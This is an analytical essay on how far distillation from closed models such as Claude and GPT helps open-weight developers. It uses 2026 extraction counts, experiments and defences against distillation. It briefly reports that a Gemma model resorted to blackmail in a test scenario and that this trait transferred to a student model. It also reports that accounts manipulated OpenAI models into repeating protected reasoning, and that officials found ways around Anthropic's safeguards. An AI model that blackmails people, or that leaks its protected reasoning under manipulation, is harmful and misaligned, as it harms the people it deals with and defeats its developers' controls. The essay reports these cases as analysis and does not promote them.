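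This effect is of little use for detecting closed teachers because it is reliable only when the teacher and student start from the same base model, as in Nature Asia's example of two GPT-4.1 models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains relatively few parameters.

More ordinary traits can pass between unrelated models. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy started with a Gemma model that often expresses distress when users keep telling it that it is wrong, and trained a Qwen base model on its answers to 20,000 prompts. Although Conmy had first removed every example in which a judge model found any negative emotion, the student still expressed more distress than one trained on Llama's answers. Removing every answer that mentioned Google or Gemma stopped the student from calling itself Gemma but did not reduce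 the distress it expressed.

But a developer can also remove a trait, even by accident. In another of Conmy's experiments, a Llama model trained on Qwen's answers began denying about 35% of documented facts on subjects that China censors, up from 1%, although almost none of the training prompts concerned China. Adding 660 questions on such subjects with honest answers cut the rate to about 5%. A trait may also transfer to one student and not another. Training on the outputs of a Gemma model that nearly always resorted to blackmail in a test scenario had no effect on a Qwen model's blackmail rate, but raised an Nvidia model's from 5% to 26%. The absence of a trait is therefore weak evidence that a model wasn't exposed to a teacher.

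### Second-hand exposure

A developer can also train on the outputs of an open-weight model that learned from a closed one. Inkling, an open-weight model that the American company Thinking Machines released in July 2026, may be an example. Thinking Machines says it pretrained Inkling from scratch, then began fine-tuning with synthetic data from open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) also reported the use of Kimi's data. The model card that accompanies the download mentions synthetic data but not which models generated it.

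Anthropic alleges that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs but doesn't say which versions of Kimi were involved. If K2.5 was one of them, Inkling learned indirectly from Claude. Anthropic's records couldn't show this, because Thinking Machines would not have needed to send Claude any requests.

Longer chains are possible. Rawat and colleagues found that R1 was by far the best match for QwQ-32B, which Alibaba released two months after R1. Guha and colleagues then used QwQ-32B to write their 1.2 million traces. If R1 learned from o1, a student trained on those traces would be three steps removed from OpenAI's o1. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traced the origins of four recent releases and verified 350 links in which an earlier model or dataset was used to generate, filter or otherwise prepare training data.

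Lambert points out that strong open-weight teachers reduce developers' need for Claude or GPT. But estimating how far open models would lag without training on closed models' outputs would still require tracing each chain of teachers back to the closed models where it began.

### From exposure to its amount and effect

A model can test positive after very different amounts of training on another model's outputs. In one of Rawat and colleagues' experiments, the correct teacher ranked first after the student had trained on only 32 answers.

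Similarity scores also don't reliably measure how much a model trained on another's outputs. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on their evaluation data, its similarity to GPT-4o on one set of prompts rose from 3.6 after one pass to 4.2 after three. But DeepSeek trained all six of R1's students on the same 800,000 examples, and their similarity to R1 ranged from 3.2 to 3.8, with the smallest Llama and the smallest Qwen scoring lowest. So a higher score can reflect a larger student rather than more exposure. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) suggests that inherited traits might eventually indicate the amount. But its experiments compare each teacher with a matched one that lacks the trait, and outsiders don't have a matched teacher for a released model.

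Detecting a teacher reveals even less about how much it helped. The method identified the teachers of all 19 of Rawat and colleagues' laboratory students, each trained on about 1,000 answers, but the students' gains on MATH-500 ranged from 1.4 to 13.6 points. The team had started with 24 students and dropped five that had just as much exposure but failed to improve on at least one of two mathematics tests.

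Inkling's developer, Thinking Machines, has confirmed the exposure, but its effect is still unclear. The company says that fine-tuning on synthetic data used a small fraction of its computation and that most went into reinforcement learning, with over 30 million attempts at tasks. Inkling scored 63.8% on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, and Kimi K2.5 scored 51.3%, so imitating Kimi can't account for the whole result. But the fine-tuning could still have had a large effect, because training on reasoning traces can determine how well later reinforcement learning works. Thinking Machines gives no scores for a version of Inkling trained without the synthetic data.

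## How much does distillation add to the strongest open models?

Nobody has publicly measured how much distillation adds to the strongest open-weight models, and informed estimates differ widely. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer reach a given level of ability with several times less computation. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, thinks the effect is real but shrinking and often overstated. Ben Thompson, a technology-business analyst, argues in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (July 2026) that distillation gives Chinese developers a big advantage that has grown over the past year. Lambert and Thompson both base their views on the growing importance of reinforcement learning but reach opposite conclusions.

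### How much computation does it save?

Epoch's estimate is a *compute multiplier*, which is how many times more training computation a developer would need to reach the same scores without distillation. The leading closed developers have roughly ten times the computing power of many rivals, so Epoch asked in April 2026 whether distillation could make up for that difference. It concluded that distillation probably narrows the gap severalfold without closing it, and that a developer interested in only a few narrow abilities could save much more computation. Epoch called its evidence patchy and its conclusion a weak guess.

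The most direct evidence comes from the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. A developer would have needed several times more computation to match these models' GPQA scores by pretraining alone, and at least a hundred times more to match their MATH scores.

The way compute multipliers are calculated could explain part of this difference. Suppose ten times as much pretraining raises the score on one test by 20 points and on another by 5. If distillation raises a student's score by 15 points on both, it would appear to match about six times as much pretraining on the first test and a thousand times as much on the second. For the same gain, the multiplier is larger on tests where extra pretraining helps less, so a large multiplier doesn't necessarily mean that the student learned a lot.

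Distillation should also be compared with reinforcement learning rather than extra pretraining, because a developer without a teacher model could run its own reinforcement learning with far less compute than a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take. In DeepSeek's experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, the version trained with reinforcement learning alone came within 3 points of the distilled version on MATH and within about 7 on GPQA. Most of the apparent saving in compute on MATH therefore comes from training a model to reason, which a developer can do without a teacher.

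DeepSeek's own paper describes ordinary fine-tuning of these students on R1's text, so the example also applies to closed teachers if the developer can obtain their reasoning. A note in Epoch's essay says instead that the students learned from R1's token probabilities, which a closed model's customers could not do.

Epoch also cites Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with one-sixth as many training tokens. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so for models of equal size this is a sixfold saving. Epoch treats it as an upper bound on what distillation saved, because distillation was only one part of the training recipe. The bound applies only to that project, and a developer with a better teacher might save more. The sixfold figure also excludes the computation that produced the teachers' answers. According to Interconnects,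 generating Olmo 3's synthetic data took millions of hours of chip time. A developer that buys answers from a closed model doesn't have to run that computation itself.

The rest of Epoch's evidence concerns small models from closed developers. Judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Preference votes are weak evidence of ability, since crowd workers also approved of the ChatGPT imitations in 2023, and Epoch notes that mini models often do worse on tests of factual recall. OpenAI also has an advantage over outsiders because it can see its own models' probabilities and hidden reasoning. Outsiders would find it even harder to copy Meta's method for some Llama 4 models, which trained alongside a much larger teacher and saw as much data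 as it did.

All these examples involve students much smaller than the strongest open-weight models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, while the largest R1 student in Epoch's comparison has 32 billion. The examples don't show how much a closed teacher adds to a model of Kimi's size whose developer also has a capable reinforcement-learning programme. The saving for such a model may be less than several-fold.

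If the figure did apply, though, the effect on the lag would be large. Without distillation, a developer would have to wait until its own effective computation, meaning chips and better methods together, had grown enough to make up for the lost saving. For a compute multiplier $m$ and effective computation that grows by a factor of $G$ each year,

$$\text{delay in months} = 12 \times \frac{\ln m}{\ln G}$$

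A multiplier of 3 would be worth nearly six months if $G$ were 10 and nearly ten months if $G$ were 4. Both growth rates are only assumptions, but adding either delay to the four-month lag that Epoch measured in May 2026 would more than double it.

### Why reinforcement learning might make teachers less important

Lambert argues that a teacher's answers mainly help a model start learning a skill, during mid-training and supervised fine-tuning. Most later gains come from reinforcement learning, in which the model has to make its own attempts.

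Fine-tuning on a teacher's examples before reinforcement learning can make a large difference. Reinforcement-learning methods such as GRPO compare several attempts at the same task and reward the better ones, so the model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt fails. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of task once in 1,000 attempts. With 16 attempts per task, it will succeed at least once on only 1.6% of tasks. If fine-tuning raises its success rate to one in ten, it will succeed at least once on 81% of tasks.

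From that point on, the model can learn from its own successes. A developer can also get there without a teacher, either by starting with easier tasks or by collecting the model's rare successes and fine-tuning on them, which in this example would take about 1,000 attempts for each success. That is expensive for long tasks but affordable for short ones. On this view, the teacher saves the developer the cost of getting started, but not the cost of the training that follows.

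Published training recipes are consistent with this account. According to Lambert's summaries, Z.ai trained GLM-5 with one stage of supervised fine-tuning, then separate stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent tasks and general use. Moonshot fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 on text alone, then used reinforcement learning for coding, vision, reasoning and agent tasks together. Readers can't tell from the number of stages how much each one contributed, but a developer relying mainly on copied answers would have little reason to build all of this.

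Lambert and Brand say in *Open models recap*, a podcast recorded in July 2026, that a developer could once get very close to the frontier just by fine-tuning more, for example on a million records of a closed model's work as an agent, but that fine-tuning now accounts for less of the final result. They think a few samples from a closed model can still gain a developer a few months in a specific area where OpenAI or Anthropic is far ahead. In mathematics and programming, they expect that open developers, like closed ones, are writing difficult new problems and running reinforcement learning on them.

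Some developers now add a step called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. A developer first trains several specialist models, one for each kind of task. The final model then attempts the tasks itself, and training moves its probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. This is a form of probability matching, so a closed model can't serve as a specialist. Lambert says this step makes the effect of earlier fine-tuning on a teacher's answers harder to trace in the final model.

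### Is the strongest model the best teacher?

In fully open recipes, stronger models have not reliably been better teachers, so a new Claude or GPT doesn't necessarily give open developers a better source of training data. Lambert and Brand point out that the best open fine-tuning dataset for reasoning still uses answers from QwQ-32B, an old and fairly small model. Many researchers have tried replacing it with a newer, much stronger model, but this fails to improve the student, and nobody has found out why. One possible reason is that the student's mid-training data already resembles the output of Qwen models, so a developer would have to redo mid-training before a different teacher could help.

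Lambert and Brand, who work on open models, say they don't know whether fine-tuning Olmo on Claude's reasoning traces would make it any smarter, even with unlimited access to those traces. That uncertainty is hard to reconcile with the idea that access to Claude is enough to produce a near-Claude model. If an older open-weight model works equally well as a teacher, the student isn't benefiting from the closed model's lead, and losing access to the closed model would barely set the developer back.

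But the evidence comes from open projects with limited budgets and mostly small student models. Ren and colleagues found that stronger base models gain much more from the same traces, so a large model from Moonshot might benefit from a teacher that is useless to a small one. Lambert and Brand suspect that Chinese developers have made progress on learning from strong teachers. The difficulty of using a strong teacher could therefore mean that distillation adds little, or that it adds a lot for the few developers who know how to do it.

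They also argue that if distillation were the main reason for the success of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, other developers could easily match them by training on their outputs. Both models are open-weight, so anyone can collect their full reasoning traces. Yet fine-tuning on such traces has not produced many equally good models. This shows that distillation is not sufficient, but its contribution could still be large. A developer might need a strong base model, good reinforcement learning and a good teacher, and fall months behind if it lost any one of them.

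### The case for a large and growing effect

Thompson claims that learning an ability from a finished closed model costs much less than working out how to train it, but doesn't claim that distillation explains all of the Chinese developers' success. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, which Thompson quotes, credits those developers with world-class researchers, strong base models and substantial computing power, but says that distillation shortens the costly last stretch from a strong base model to a near-frontier system.

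That last stretch largely determines the measured lag. At the frontier's recent pace, gaining one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes almost a month. If Kimi K3 would have scored 3 points lower without any closed teacher, its lag would have been about two and a half months longer. So even if Lambert is right that most of a model's ability comes from elsewhere, distillation could still be a large part of why it is so close to the frontier.

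Sequoia adds that every advance by a closed developer gives others a new model to distill, so the benefit recurs. Developers of American open-weight models who obey the closed companies' terms have to discover the same abilities themselves or wait to learn them from Chinese models. Thompson says this is why American open-weight models are worse than Chinese ones. It may be one reason, but American and Chinese developers also differ in computing power, experience and how many staff they put on a single model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of distillation.

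Interconnects gives another reason why distillation might help Chinese developers more than others. Export controls leave some of them with more money than they can spend on chips. Buying a closed model's answers lets them spend that money on computation anyway. Getting around an API ban is easier than smuggling and installing tens of thousands of chips, and the developer pays only for what it uses. At the $30 per million output tokens that Stratechery quotes for Sol, a leading closed model, 400 billion tokens would cost about $12 million. That is much less than the cost of a large computing cluster, though it doesn't show how useful the answers would be.

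Thompson's most disputed claim is that reinforcement learning has made distillation *more* valuable, because Chinese developers can use the leading closed models as teachers instead of building training environments from scratch. Lambert and Brand take this to mean that a closed model grades the student's attempts during training, which they consider unrealistic. A large final run can involve 20 to 40 million attempts. They say that having a leading closed model grade them all would be extremely expensive and slow, and might work no better than the developer's own specialised grader.

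The expense of grading may be less of an obstacle than they suggest. Suppose a run has 30 million attempts of 50,000 tokens each, and the grader writes 1,000 tokens about each. At Sol's prices of $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written, grading everything once would cost $8.4 million. Much longer attempts would cost more, but a company of Alibaba's size could still afford to grade them. Speed is a stronger objection, since expensive chips would sit idle waiting for grades. Lambert and Brand say the ideal grader runs on the same chips as the student or close to them.

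The number of requests also limits how much grading a closed model could have done. Grading every attempt in a run of 30 million attempts would take 30 million exchanges. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February, only some of which were for grading, would cover at most 0.5% of such a run. This supports Lambert's view that DeepSeek was running a small experiment or preparing its own grader. The 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in September would be enough for five such runs, but Anthropic doesn't say that Alibaba used them for grading.

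Closed models can help with reinforcement learning more cheaply by writing the tasks, because a developer can use each task hundreds of times. With 50,000 tasks and 600 attempts at each, the student would make 30 million attempts, and the closed model would only have to write the tasks and the programs that check the answers. Anthropic says some distillers want tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning. Lambert and Brand say the main problem in current data research is writing hard tasks that a model can't cheat on. If closed models can write such tasks well, Thompson may be right that the growth of reinforcement learning makes them more useful, though not mainly as graders.

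A developer that combines a teacher's answers with newer methods and its own reinforcement learning can also overtake the teacher on some tasks. Lambert writes on Interconnects that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was at one time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of this to good distillation from versions of Opus. This is a counterexample to Xu's claim, on the Interconnected blog, that a student can never be more capable than its teacher. Such a developer is less likely to overtake the closed frontier, because the closed developer will usually have a newer model by then.

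### From exchanges to tokens

Counts of requests to Claude give a rough idea of the scale of distillation. Anthropic's February 2026 counts for MiniMax and Moonshot add up to 16.4 million exchanges. Interconnects assumes that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens and estimates a total of about 150 to 400 billion tokens. For comparison, the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 had about 20 billion tokens.

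The table applies the same assumption to each count, including the two overlapping ones for Alibaba.

| Count | Exchanges | Tokens at 10,000 to 25,000 each | Multiple of Olmo 3's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February 2026 | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Moonshot, February | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | 2 to 4 |
| MiniMax, February | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | 7 to 16 |
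| Alibaba, June | 28.8 million | 288 to 720 billion | 14 to 36 |
| Alibaba, September | 151 million | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion | 76 to 189 |

Lambert thinks 150 to 400 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's later training, and that a fine-tuning set ten times the size of Olmo 3's would be very reasonable. Epoch makes a similar comparison with more cautious figures. It assumes 10 million exchanges for MiniMax at 10,000 tokens each, or 100 billion tokens, whereas DeepSeek trained its distilled models on about 4 billion tokens of R1's answers.

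But the amount of distinct text could be much smaller. When an AI agent works through an API, each request normally includes the whole history of the task. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and each step adds 1,000 tokens. The 50 exchanges will total 1.275 million tokens, an average of 25,500 each, which is close to the top of Lambert's range. But they will contain only 50,000 tokens of distinct text. If every exchange in the February count for MiniMax and Moonshot belonged to tasks like this, the 16.4 million exchanges would contain about 16 billion tokens of distinct text, less than Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. Anthropic says both developers were interested in coding and agent work, where such repetition is common.

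Even an exact token count would not be enough to determine how much the student models gained, because many replies are never used for training. The quality of the replies that are used also matters. Guha and colleagues found that datasets of similar size produced students of very different ability.

A small volume doesn't prove that the effect is small, either. Muennighoff and colleagues' student model improved greatly in mathematics after training on only a thousand traces. Lambert calls DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for training its next model, and by volume they are, but a better reason to expect little effect is that DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model, so it didn't need Claude to start developing that skill. The same number of exchanges could help a developer entering a new area much more.

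### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing the points gained during a training stage with how much the final score depends on that stage. The contribution of fine-tuning on a closed model's answers is the difference between the final score and the score the developer would have reached without it. In a hypothetical example, a base model scores 20, this fine-tuning raises it to 30, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 70. Although the score rose only 10 points during fine-tuning, fine-tuning contributed 25 points if reinforcement learning on the base model would have stalled at 45, and 2 points if it would have reached 68.

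The first disputed fact is therefore how much the result of a long reinforcement-learning run depends on its starting point. The evidence so far is mixed. DeepSeek has trained a large model to reason without worked examples, but *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* found that earlier training on visible reasoning was essential when problems were few or rewards unreliable. Those conditions are probably more common in new areas, which fits Lambert and Brand's expectation that closed teachers help most there.

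The answer also depends on what would replace the closed teacher. Lambert and Brand ask how much 10 million tokens from the latest Claude would add compared with the same amount from an open-weight model two generations older, with the rest of the training unchanged. They doubt that anyone who knows will publish the answer, because that would reveal how they obtained Claude's reasoning. If the two models worked nearly equally well as teachers, losing access to Claude would barely affect how far open models lag behind closed ones, at least until the open-weight teachers became outdated. But this experiment would not measure the full effect of distillation, because the open-weight teacher may itself have been trained on a closed model's outputs.

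Data written by human experts is another possible replacement. By July 2026, Lambert and Brand were hearing about new Chinese companies selling training data. Only a few months earlier, developers had told them during a visit that they hardly used outside data. Lambert and Brand are cautious about both reports, but if accurate, the reports support Xu's prediction that a Chinese data industry would grow with demand, and they make losing closed models as teachers look less serious.

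The third dispute is over how large a disadvantage distillation has to make up for. Epoch's tenfold figure compares spending on computing, but Anthropic uses part of its computing to serve paying customers. Lambert and Brand point out that Chinese developers have far fewer users to serve, and they think the supply of smuggled or foreign-hosted chips has increased a lot. They also suggest that following may be cheaper than leading. If the difference in training compute is less than tenfold, or if followers waste less on failed ideas, keeping the lag to four months doesn't require a large contribution from distillation.

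tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, call the influence of distillation on Chinese models plausibly significant. But they list it as just one of several ways in which Chinese developers draw on American work, alongside smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models as assistants. Evidence that Chinese developers depend on American technology therefore can't all count as evidence for distillation. A developer could lose access to closed models' answers and still have most of the other advantages on that list.

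## How do models perform without a closed teacher?

Some developers have trained, or say they have trained, strong models without another company's model as a teacher. If those models are about as close to the frontier as Kimi and Qwen, distillation is probably not the main reason open models keep up. The two most useful cases are DeepSeek's R1-Zero and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1. More evidence should come from autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI made their models much harder to distil.

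### Reinforcement learning without examples

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1-Zero and R1, both built from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1-Zero had no supervised fine-tuning. It attempted problems in mathematics, programming and science without being given worked solutions, and a program rewarded it for correct final answers and for setting out its reasoning in the requested format. During this training, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

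DeepSeek trained R1 in more stages. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand worked examples, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on the 800,000 examples it also used to train its six smaller student models, and finished with more reinforcement learning. The table gives both models' percentage scores from the *Nature* version of DeepSeek's paper.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
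| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 12.2 | 53.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 83.3 |

The extra stages added almost nothing in mathematics, and R1-Zero scored higher without them in science. They helped much more with programming and following instructions. They also made the reasoning readable, since R1-Zero tended to mix languages within one answer.

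Even the large differences don't show what a closed teacher would add, because DeepSeek says R1's worked examples came mostly from its own models. R1's first examples were solutions from R1-Zero that people and another DeepSeek model had cleaned up. A developer that gets reinforcement learning to work can therefore produce its own reasoning traces, but it needs the computing power to get that far.

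R1-Zero's base model was also trained on web pages, including answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek stopped collecting this data in July 2024, two months before o1-preview came out, so it can't have included o1's reasoning. But by then, users had been posting ChatGPT's step-by-step solutions online for a year and a half. R1-Zero therefore shows that a large model can learn long reasoning without a reasoning model to copy, but not how well the same training would work on a base model that had never been trained on a chatbot's answers.

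### MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft also tried to exclude that text. *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (Microsoft AI, 2026), published on 2 June, says the company trained its new reasoning model without distillation from other companies' models. *Building a hill-climbing machine* (Suleyman, 2026), by the head of Microsoft AI, says the same of all seven models the company launched that day. MAI-Thinking-1 is closed and available through Microsoft's service, so it doesn't affect the open-weight record. It is useful here because Microsoft, like the open developers, is trying to catch up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

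Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with about a trillion parameters that uses 35 billion of them for each token. Microsoft pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens from web pages, books, academic papers and public code, then on 3.55 trillion more selected from the same sources. Code made up more than half of the pretraining mix. Microsoft added no text generated by language models and tried to filter such text out of what it collected. It also excluded Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets. Language models helped clean some pages, but they could only keep or delete passages.

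Microsoft then started reinforcement learning from a model that had never trained on reasoning traces, as DeepSeek had with R1-Zero. It adapted DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm and used DeepSeek's prompt for the first runs. It trained three specialist models: one for science, mathematics and contest programming; one for software work and tool use; and one for helpfulness and safety. It then fine-tuned a single model on the outputs of these in-house teachers and finished with a short round of reinforcement learning.

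The report also suggests how much work a closed teacher might save. Microsoft extracted more than 5 million science and mathematics problems, largely from textbooks and academic papers, and collected 160,000 contest programming problems. For software repair, it started with 102 million proposed code changes on GitHub. About 4.87 million passed the first filters, and 265,617 became working practice tasks with reliable tests. Microsoft AI concedes that abilities are "faster to acquire" through distillation, but argues that a model that has only imitated another is less robust and harder to steer.

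### How far behind was it?

MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, 94.5% on AIME 2026 and 87.7% on LiveCodeBench. The AIME scores are too close to 100% to measure a lag meaningfully. SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, is more useful. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 52.8% on it, which Microsoft AI describes as level with Claude Opus 4.6.

OpenAI reported 55.6% for GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, so Microsoft was at least 5.7 months behind. The lag would be 3.8 months if counted from Anthropic's release of Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, but GPT-5.2 had already reached that level. Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models in 2026 was four months by its generous rule and six by its stricter one. On this test, a developer that says it had no outside teacher was about as far behind as the open developers were.

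One test is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since Microsoft chose to highlight it, and companies don't all run SWE-Bench Pro the same way. Microsoft also reports that professional raters preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a blind comparison on 1,276 tasks. Such ratings reflect how pleasant and useful the answers were more than ability on hard problems.

Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion per token, is a good open-weight comparison because it is almost the same size as Microsoft's model. By Moonshot's figures, K2.5 scored 50.7% on SWE-Bench Pro in January 2026, and its successor K2.6 scored 58.6% in April. Microsoft's model scored between the two, at 52.8%, in June, so Microsoft reached that level between six weeks and four months after Moonshot.

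This delay might be the time Moonshot saved by training on Claude's outputs, if it did so for these models. Microsoft's inexperience could equally explain it, since MAI-Thinking-1 was the company's first in-house reasoning model. If Microsoft's larger resources partly made up for not distilling, the delay understates the benefit of distilling.

Microsoft AI also compared base models, before any reinforcement learning. The test measures how well each model predicts unseen text, in bits per byte, where lower is better.

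| Base model | Parameters in use / total | Code | Questions and answers | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion / 1.6 trillion | 0.240 | 0.434 | 0.394 | 0.379 |
| Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 | 35 billion / 1 trillion | 0.244 | 0.442 | 0.398 | 0.384 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion / 1 trillion | 0.248 | 0.446 | 0.404 | 0.385 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 billion / 685 billion | 0.251 | 0.455 | 0.415 | 0.408 |
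| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 0.259 | 0.463 | 0.439 | 0.428 |

Excluding model-written text doesn't seem to have hurt Microsoft's base model, MAI-Base-1. It came second to a considerably larger DeepSeek model on all four tests. But Microsoft had advantages in this comparison. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so pretraining MAI-Base-1 took about 2.4 times as much computation. The code test used Microsoft's own software, and vendors wrote the other tests to order. If the vendors' writers were people, those tests favour a model trained on human writing. A base model trained on millions of chatbot solutions might predict human writing slightly worse and still be better at solving problems.

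### Why Microsoft is an imperfect control

The ideal comparison would be with a second Moonshot that had the same staff, chips and money but no access to closed models. Microsoft is a very different company. It pretrained on 8,192 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which Chinese companies can't legally buy, and it could pay several vendors for expert-written prompts, programming problems and human ratings. A small company that gave up distillation could not replace it with comparable chips and purchased data.

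Microsoft also had help that doesn't count as distillation. An October 2025 agreement confirmed its rights to OpenAI's models and confidential research methods. If it used those methods, it could have a small method gap without training on OpenAI's outputs. Its result would then be weak evidence of how an outsider would do.

Some exposure to other companies' models is likely too. Microsoft collected web pages until September 2025 and PDFs until December 2025, when chatbot text was already widespread, and no filter catches all of it. *Microsoft strikes out on its own* notes that Microsoft hasn't disclosed its full list of datasets and data providers. Microsoft also used conversations from Copilot, its consumer chatbot, for reinforcement learning in one part of the model's later training. Copilot has long run on OpenAI's models, so these conversations would have included their replies. But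 in reinforcement learning a model is trained on replies it generates itself, so it would not have learned to reproduce OpenAI's.

The role of AI judges is the least clear point. Microsoft used language models to grade answers, rewrite problems, write instructions and create more than 150 simulated workplaces for tool use, but doesn't name the models when describing these steps. If some came from another company, Microsoft could still say that it didn't distil in the usual sense, but Anthropic complained about requests from MiniMax and DeepSeek that included similar work.

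MAI-Thinking-1 shows that a rich and well-connected company can get within about six months of the frontier on a difficult coding test without training on a closed rival's answers. That counts against the strongest claims for distillation, that followers can't keep up without it. It doesn't show how far behind Moonshot or Z.ai would be without distillation.

### Limits on access in 2026

A better comparison would follow the same developers before and after they lost access to closed models. Something close to that loss of access began gradually in 2026. In June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with restrictions intended to keep Chinese AI developers out, then partly retreated after Western researchers complained (Constantin (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 curbs*). The same week, the US Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newest models because officials had reportedly found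 ways around their safeguards (Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Neither step ended distillation of Claude, since Anthropic's later counts include heavy traffic from DeepSeek and Moonshot in July.

Hiding the reasoning traces had not kept them secret either. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from 30 September, describes accounts that had been manipulating its models into repeating their protected reasoning since at least the first week of July. Open developers may therefore have had more of this material in mid-2026 than the official interfaces provided.

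In the autumn, Anthropic strengthened its defences by restricting access to Claude's reasoning, adding filters that detect attempts to extract it and making repeated attempts more expensive. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), dated 12 October, says early evidence points to a 90 to 99 per cent fall in the data that distillers collect. According to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Anthropic also closed tens of thousands of accounts and says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing the traffic.

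OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* followed on 20 November with a similar combination of measures. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026).

These figures measure how hard extraction has become, not how much open developers have lost. OpenAI's figure comes from its own simulated attacks, and real distillers will try others. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. The remaining extraction could also be substantial. Alibaba's September count might represent 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. If the fall applied to all of them, 15 to 380 billion would remain over a similar period. For comparison, the whole fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 had about 20 billion tokens.

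Anthropic measured how much worse a student model performs without its teacher's full reasoning. A model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, an easier relative of SWE-Bench Pro, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%, Wallstreetcn reports. The best closed models took about six months to improve by that much in 2025, from Claude Sonnet 4 in May to Claude Opus 4.5 in November. OpenAI also found that training on exact reasoning traces worked better than training on summaries in a test on programming and defensive security, and the advantage remained after a little reinforcement learning.

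Six months is a large effect, but it probably overstates the loss for a company like Moonshot. A long run of reinforcement learning could recover much of the difference, as it did in mathematics for R1-Zero. The comparison also leaves out whatever the summaries contributed, because the student trained on them was still learning from Claude.

### What the next releases could show

Different views of distillation lead to different predictions. Anthropic's view implies that overseas developers will fall behind if the defences hold, while Xu's implies that the lag will grow and then shrink again. Lambert and Brand's doubts about stronger teachers suggest that the lag will barely change.

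The formula for the measured lag shows how far apart these predictions are. Suppose open models are six months behind and the newest teacher they can use is three months old. Distillation might cover two-thirds of the distance to the teacher, with a no-teacher lag of 12 months, or one-fifth of the distance, with a no-teacher lag of 6.75 months. If developers can't get outputs from any newer closed model, and their own methods keep pace with the frontier, their teacher gets a month older every month until it is no better than what they could build alone. Open models would then be 12 months behind in the first case and 6.75 months behind in the second.

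| Months after the cut-off | Lag if distillation covers two-thirds | Lag if it covers one-fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 10.0 | 6.8 |
| 9 | 12.0 | 6.8 |

After three months the two cases differ by less than a month and a half, which is hard to distinguish from the usual movement between releases. After nine months they differ by more than five months. Real changes would probably be slower, because developers can still train on their earlier traces and one another's open-weight models. Wallstreetcn also reports Anthropic's warning that distillers will move to less protected models if other companies don't follow.

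The gap shows no sign of widening yet, but it is too early to expect that. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka estimated on 3 December to be 93 days behind the frontier, came out less than a month after Anthropic announced tighter access and before OpenAI did. If a new training run takes about three months, the first models trained mostly after both companies tightened access will appear from late February 2027.

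The most informative comparison would then be between followers that depended on closed teachers to different degrees. Alibaba and ByteDance are both large Chinese companies subject to the same chip controls, but Anthropic attributes more exchanges to Alibaba than to anyone else, while ByteDance reportedly forbids distillation. If Alibaba's lag grew by four months over the next year and ByteDance's by one, the three-month difference would be a reasonable first estimate of what Alibaba had gained from access. The comparison works even though ByteDance's best models are closed. Microsoft's next models could be a further check, since the new defences should not affect them.

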